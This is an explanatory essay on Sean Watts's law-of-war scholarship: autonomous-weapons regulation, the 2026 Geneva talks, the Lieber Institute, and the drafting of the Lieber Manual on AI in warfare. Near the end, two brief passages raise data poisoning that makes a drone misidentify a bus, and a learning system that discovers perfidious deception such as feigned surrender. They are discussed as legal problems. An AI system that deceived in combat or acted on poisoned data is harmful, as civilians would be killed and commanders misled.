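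Medical compatibility was also unfavorable to regulation, because an autonomous gun fires the same bullets as any other gun. The result for novelty was unclear. Whether autonomous weapons had already been deployed depended on how they were defined. At least 30 countries had systems, mostly defensive and under human supervision, that used artificial intelligence to choose targets, and Israel had the Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars by itself. On a narrower definition, fully autonomous weapons were not yet in service.

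Reeves and colleagues departed from Watts on disruptiveness, apparently without meaning to. They wrote that strong powers had historically been willing to accept rules on weapons that threatened their position. Watts had also thought that strong powers want such rules, but he argued that the rules rarely hold. Reeves and colleagues suggested that fear of armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons might encourage limits on sales. In 2017 ISIS was already carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria, using modified commercial technology.

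Notoriety was the factor that most favored the campaign. In a 2018 Ipsos poll across 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz had found that Americans became more supportive when they understood that the weapons would protect US troops. Public opinion that changes this easily probably gives governments little reason to give up a useful weapon.

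Reeves and colleagues noted two problems with using the model. Most of Watts's cases were attempts at a complete ban, whereas the most likely outcome for autonomous weapons was a set of rules. His cases also concerned single weapons, while the term "autonomous weapons" could include drones, missile defenses and aircraft with different traits. A mobile system that hunts people and a fixed one that shoots down incoming missiles might deserve opposite scores.

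The older law on landmines may be the better precedent for those who want rules on how autonomous weapons are used. Lewis (2015), in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, based a proposal on the amended landmine protocol, which restricts how armies use mines without abolishing them. Mines are a closer comparison than lasers because a mine, like an autonomous weapon, can kill without anyone choosing the particular victim.

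### When to start regulating

A government that waits to learn what a weapon does may no longer be able to control it. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. A technology is easy to restrain early on, when nobody knows enough about the harm, but restraint has become slow and expensive by the time the harm is clear.

Neil Renic, a researcher on weapons and the law of war, argued that the best time to regulate a weapon is when people expect a battle-ready version very soon but nobody has yet used it. He called this the "viability window" in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Efforts to ban blinding lasers, for example, had made no progress for almost a decade because many governments regarded the weapons as science fiction. By the mid-1990s companies were preparing to sell them, and previously indifferent governments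 began to pay attention.

Renic's argument improves on the deployment trait by recognizing that governments have no reason to act on a weapon that seems remote. If States tolerated bans just because they did not have the weapons, campaigners should start as early as possible. He admitted that lasers were an imperfect comparison, since permanent blindness is an especially horrifying injury and autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. He also accepted that the military benefits of autonomous weapons might be too great for any ban.

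His later work, as described by the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, uses six historical cases to compare regulating a weapon before its first use, early in its use and after long use. There is a good case that early regulation helps even if the first attempt fails. In 1868 European States renounced small exploding bullets. Their agreement did not cover the expanding "dum-dum" bullet that Britain developed in the 1890s, but it gave other governments a precedent for banning that bullet in 1899, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907. The balloon ban had little effect on later air warfare, but in 1907 States agreed not to bombard undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase meant to include attack from the air.

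Britain's position on air warfare also complicates the theory. Britain refused the balloon ban in 1899 but supported its renewal in 1907, when it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The prospect of an effective weapon can therefore increase support for a ban among States that expect their rivals to benefit more. Watts would reply that such support seldom produces a lasting rule, and the bombing of cities in both world wars is strong evidence for this.

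### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The viability window has probably closed for many autonomous weapons. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, they cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the 2025 US National Security Strategy promises dominance in these weapons, and that the defense secretary followed it in January 2026 with a plan to accelerate military AI.

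Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which they earlier added the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Russia delayed the start by disputing observers' rights, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). At the midpoint, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules, well over half the number of parties (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty negotiated within a year.

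They did not get it. An all-night session ended shortly before 5am on November 21 without overcoming Russia's opposition, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also stresses the failure to agree on negotiating a binding ban.

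Watts's forecast was right. Ten years later there is neither a ban nor a specific treaty, and "the immediate future" has surely passed. But this is weak support for the six traits. The convention works by consensus, so one determined State can block a treaty that most others want, and someone who knew only that rule and Russia's position could have made the same forecast.

The traits look less favorable to a ban than they did in 2016. This 2026 scoring is an independent estimate, not Watts's. Use in Ukraine has removed much of the doubt about the weapons' effectiveness and moved the deployment trait toward resistance to regulation. Disruptiveness also favors resistance, since cheap drones let a weaker army threaten expensive tanks and ships. The score for medical compatibility has not changed. Only notoriety clearly helps the campaign for a ban. Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous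 Weapons Systems*, had already called a ban "destined to fail" because most major powers were intent on fielding the weapons.

Limits on use have better prospects. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer considers a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over force difficult to achieve but feasible. The Geneva mandate allows for such a rule, but the text needs consensus, so Russia or any other party can block it again.

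States that want more could leave the consensus process, as they did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. AMC Insights (2026) recommends this for autonomous weapons, with a deadline and majority voting. The largest military powers would not join at first, but the cluster munitions treaty has made using those weapons harmful to any State's reputation.

Recent withdrawals weaken that argument. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and in the same year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban. All five border Russia and cited the threat it poses. Landmines had been Watts's best example of a campaign making a resistant weapon tolerant of regulation, and for these States the change lasted only until they thought they might need the mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start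 because the weapons are already in use in Ukraine.

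## West Point, the Lieber Institute and the manual on AI in warfare

Watts taught summer courses at West Point as a reservist before he moved there. By spring 2021 he was involved in a course for senior cadets, and that August the University of Reading's *Security and armed conflict experts become visiting professors* (2021) called him director of the Lieber Institute. He at first kept his chair at Creighton in Omaha, and an undated University of Reading biography describes him as "on leave" from it. The biography in his February 2023 book does not mention Creighton, and Texas Tech University listed the chair among his past posts in fall 2025. He had therefore moved permanently by 2025, and probably by early 2023.

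Watts now holds West Point's Constitutional and Military Law Chair. The academy's core curriculum includes a course on constitutional and military law, which covers some law of war. Law majors must take a full course on the law of war and can also take an advanced course on it or a course on cyber law.

### The Lieber Institute

Shane Reeves founded the institute in 2016 while heading the law department, according to a speaker biography from WyTeacherCon, a teachers' conference. He is the same Reeves who later applied Watts's six traits to autonomous weapons. Like Watts, he had been an armor officer and studied law at William & Mary before becoming a judge advocate.

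The institute is named after the Lieber Code, the instructions on the conduct of war that the Union army issued in 1863, during the American Civil War. Francis Lieber was its main drafter. The code covered the protection of civilians and the humane treatment of prisoners regardless of race, and it later influenced the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions. West Point began teaching it soon after the army issued it, and Lieber's son became a law professor there in 1878.

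The Lieber Institute describes its purpose as keeping the law of war relevant in current conflicts. It reasons that rules work only if people still understand and accept them, and that governments and lawyers no longer agree on many topics. It runs research projects and workshops, helps shape what cadets study, and supports trips to the sites of war crimes in Europe and Asia. Each summer it teaches scholars without military experience how armies plan and conduct operations.

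The institute was originally called the Lieber Institute for Law and Land Warfare. A fundraising brochure still used that name in May 2022. Watts's 2023 book has the old name on its cover and the present one, Law and Warfare, in its preface, so the change probably came around then. The shorter name suits an institute that also works on cyber operations and war at sea.

Watts helps run both of the institute's publications. *Articles of War*, which Reeves co-founded, is an online journal of short legal analyses by scholars and practitioners. Its *Editorial Board* page lists Watts and Colonel Joshua Berry as editors-in-chief. NATO's military headquarters in Europe said the journal's series on the war in Ukraine had helped its legal office with urgent questions. The journal does not endorse what it publishes, and its authors do not speak for the Army.

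Lieber Studies is a book series from Oxford University Press, and Watts is one of its general editors. Each fall the institute invites specialists to a workshop on one subject, and their papers become an edited volume. *Prisoners of war in contemporary conflict* (Schmitt and Koschnitzky, 2023), the eighth volume, followed a new Red Cross commentary on the treatment of prisoners. Watts wrote a book about the same commentary.

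### A guide to the Red Cross commentary on prisoners of war

The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 sets out how States must treat prisoners of war. In 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross published an updated commentary on it, nearly 2,000 pages long. In *The West Point Companion to the ICRC Updated Commentary*, Watts (2023) went through that commentary article by article. He wrote mainly for cadets, who may one day be responsible for prisoners, but also for military lawyers, judges and other practitioners. The book grew out of the spring 2021 course, in which 15 law majors studied the commentary for a semester.

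Watts had worked on the project he was reviewing. He had read drafts for the Red Cross during most of the project and had written the comments on three articles about moving prisoners after they arrive in a camp. He disclosed this in the preface and added that some of his remarks on other articles had influenced the final text, but many had not.

One of his examples is whether prisoners of war have a right to be present at their own trial. Article 105 of the Convention entitles them to a lawyer, witnesses and an interpreter, but does not mention being present. The commentary acknowledged this, but noted that the First Additional Protocol of 1977 guarantees presence, and concluded that presence is "integral" to the right of defense under the Convention too. Watts objected that this brought a less widely accepted treaty in "through the back door". He saw the Convention's silence as an opportunity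 for States to address the matter.

His objection was about method, and he was not arguing for trials in prisoners' absence. The practical difference for American forces is probably small. The United States never joined the Protocol, but it announced in 2011 that it would apply the article's principles to people it detains in wars between States.

He thought the commentary was better when it admitted uncertainty or gave practical advice. For example, it called the question of when an escape is complete "unsettled". The question matters because a State may not punish recaptured prisoners for an earlier escape that succeeded, but may discipline them for one that failed. Watts also praised its advice to compare the dangers of the available options when considering whether to evacuate prisoners in vehicles that carry ammunition.

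He worried more broadly that readers would mistake the commentary for the law. Jean Pictet, who edited the original Red Cross commentaries of 1952 to 1960, had warned that only States could give an official interpretation. The US Supreme Court nevertheless called Pictet's work "the official commentary" in its 2006 *Hamdan* decision. In *Interpretation in the Updated GCIII Commentary*, published in Articles of War, Watts argued that the updated version's variety of interpretive methods made it interesting for scholars but a "fraught source" for practitioners, who need settled meanings.

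### Drafting the Lieber Manual

Watts soon led a large interpretive project himself, an expert manual on how existing international law applies to artificial intelligence in war. Its directors and drafters met to begin work on January 15, 2025, and first called it the West Point Manual. It is now titled the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, and the Lieber Institute describes it as a practical guide for commanders and their legal advisers.

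Watts and Michael Schmitt lead the project. Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manuals, is a professor at the University of Reading and was formerly a distinguished scholar at West Point (the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Michael Schmitt*). The managing director is Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris. Her doctorate is on military decision-support tools and the law of war (Just Security's *Klaudia Klonowska*). Scott Sullivan, a West Point law professor, is a drafter and the main adviser on technology (Lawfare's *Scott Sullivan*).

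Partner institutions hold workshops on particular parts of the law, and several have contributed directly to the draft. The US Naval War College spent a week on maritime law in 2025 and a week on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials in 2026. Brigham Young University covered operations that do not amount to attacks, and the Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy covered cyber operations. The University of Texas brought in AI companies. Other partners include the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, New York University's Reiss Center and the US Air Force Academy.

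Most of the partners are American or European. One exception is the National University of Singapore, whose Centre for International Law hosted a workshop for the manual on April 16 and 17, 2026. A panel on Southeast Asian militaries urged the drafters to include the practice of States in the region. Customary law depends on what States generally do, so a manual based mainly on Western practice could misjudge it.

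According to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop*, Watts explained the drafting process there. Specialists write the text, editors review it, and a "red team" then attacks the draft to find weaknesses. Consultation with international experts and States is to follow. Watts said the manual should capture a broad range of reasonable legal views and not promote a single position.

This lets the manual represent disagreement more fairly but could make it harder to use. A lawyer who has ten minutes to advise on a strike wants to know what is allowed, and a list of four defensible answers may not help much. Watts had made a similar complaint about the Red Cross commentary. The manual could state which points States have settled and present competing views only on the rest.

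### From autonomous weapons to decision-support tools

The project originally focused on autonomous weapons. Watts said in Singapore that it had since widened to other military AI, including decision-support tools, which analyze information and recommend actions. Such a tool might combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to give an officer a list of suggested targets. The officer still decides whether to attack, so the tool is not an autonomous weapon.

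Leaving these tools out would have made the manual much less useful, because armies already use them to decide whom to attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover these tools. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a mistaken assumption that humans remain in control as long as a person makes the final decision. Klonowska argued in the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Klaudia Klonowska* (2025) that developments in military technology do not match the calls for human judgment, and that lawyers need to work with developers.

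The manual's scope also includes cyber tools. It will extend beyond the law of war to human rights law and the rules on when a State is responsible for a wrongful act, according to the Centre for International Law's *CIL Contributes to New West Point Manual on International Law*.

### Four problems for the drafters

In Singapore, Watts named four problems that the drafters are examining: human-machine interaction, data classification, opacity and the vulnerabilities of AI systems. The workshop report only lists them, but other speakers discussed cases that show why these problems matter.

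Human-machine interaction matters in counterfire, which means finding enemy artillery and shooting back before it moves. *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (Strauss Center, 2026) summarizes an article in which Megan Ezekannagha argued that AI could speed this up and help check targets without any change in the law. But after the software has been right fifty times in a row, an officer may trust it enough to approve the next strike without checking, a tendency known as automation bias. By then, the guns may have left and refugees may have moved into the position. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify how long a check is feasible when a delay could let the guns fire again.

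Many of the rules that protect civilian property apply to "objects", which raises the question of whether data counts as one. An army might, for example, use a phone company's location records to track enemy units while ambulance crews use them to find callers. If the records are an object, an enemy who wants to erase them must ask whether they are a military objective and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. If they are not an object, those rules might cover only the physical consequences of erasing them. Thanapat Chatinakrob, a speaker at the workshop, proposed protecting data that does the same job as physical infrastructure. That would help protect a hospital's patient records, but it would do less for the phone records, which have both military and civilian uses. He acknowledged that such dual-use data is a significant difficulty.

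Opacity means that users cannot see why a system produced a result. Colonel Bagus Jatmiko warned that software trained on foreign data could misidentify civilian ships in places such as the South China Sea. A captain might see a fishing boat labeled as hostile and be unable to tell whether the cause was its speed, its shape or a gap in the training data. Many Southeast Asian States buy such systems from abroad and lack the expertise to audit them. Testing before use would normally catch some of these errors, but Human Rights Watch warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that AI systems are hard to test by the usual methods.

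The vulnerabilities include data poisoning, in which someone secretly alters the data that a system learns from. An enemy could tamper with training images so that a drone later mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. This could happen years before a war, when the law of war does not yet apply. Samuel White, who works with the Singapore centre, said that the peacetime rules on sovereignty, intervention and force give only partial guidance. For instance, the rule against intervention requires coercion, and it is not obvious that a government has been coerced if it does not know about the tampering.

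### Clarifying existing law or making new law

Watts said that the project is not meant to create law. The drafters rely on the sources listed in the Statute of the International Court of Justice: treaties, custom and general principles of law, with court decisions and scholars' writings as secondary aids. An expert manual is at most one of those secondary aids. Watts's statement also fits his longstanding view that only States make international law.

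The view that existing law is enough is easiest to defend when an old rule clearly covers a new tool. For example, an officer who deliberately uses AI to find and kill civilians already breaks the rule of distinction. Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defense ministry who spoke in a personal capacity, said the difficulty is in applying the law, not in identifying which law applies.

The claim is harder to defend when an old rule assumes that a person is making the decisions. Perfidy, for example, includes killing an enemy by pretending to surrender. Dora Velenczei told the workshop that a system that learns by trial and error could discover such a trick without anyone programming it to. If the manual's experts called this perfidy, they would be applying the rule to deception that no human had intended, but if they did not, they would leave a gap that an army could exploit. Either way, they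 would be making a choice that States have not clearly made. The manual can report both views, but a court or a busy legal adviser might still treat the view the experts favor as settled law, as the Supreme Court did with Pictet's commentary.

Zhixiong Huang, a law professor who also spoke in Singapore, thought clarification would not be enough and argued for a new binding treaty on military AI. He said existing law leaves too much uncertain, particularly about machines that make targeting decisions and who is liable when they cause unlawful harm. He accepted that divisions between States, especially the major military powers, made a treaty politically difficult.

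Others at the workshop thought existing law could close some of the accountability gap. Mun-eon Park said people who foresee unlawful harm and go ahead anyway may still be criminally liable, although proving intent becomes harder when a machine influences the decision. Drexx Laggui described a fictional case in which an autonomous weapon kills civilians within milliseconds. Nobody could have reviewed that decision in time, but investigators could still examine who bought, tested and deployed the weapon.

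These arguments weaken Huang's case on liability more than his case on whether machines should make targeting decisions at all. Experts can explain how current rules apply to a machine that chooses its own targets, but only States can agree to prohibit one. A manual could still help negotiators by showing them where the law is unclear. It is also likely to appear before a treaty, since States have not agreed to negotiate one.

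The institute expects work on the manual to continue into 2027, and the Singapore workshop report gives 2028 as the publication date. Articles based on the workshop have appeared in a special issue of the Asia-Pacific Journal of International Humanitarian Law, and Articles of War has run a series of posts about them. Watts made his latest known public remarks on military AI in Singapore. He has since helped introduce a series in the journal on another Red Cross commentary, the 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, the treaty he first taught as a young judge advocate.
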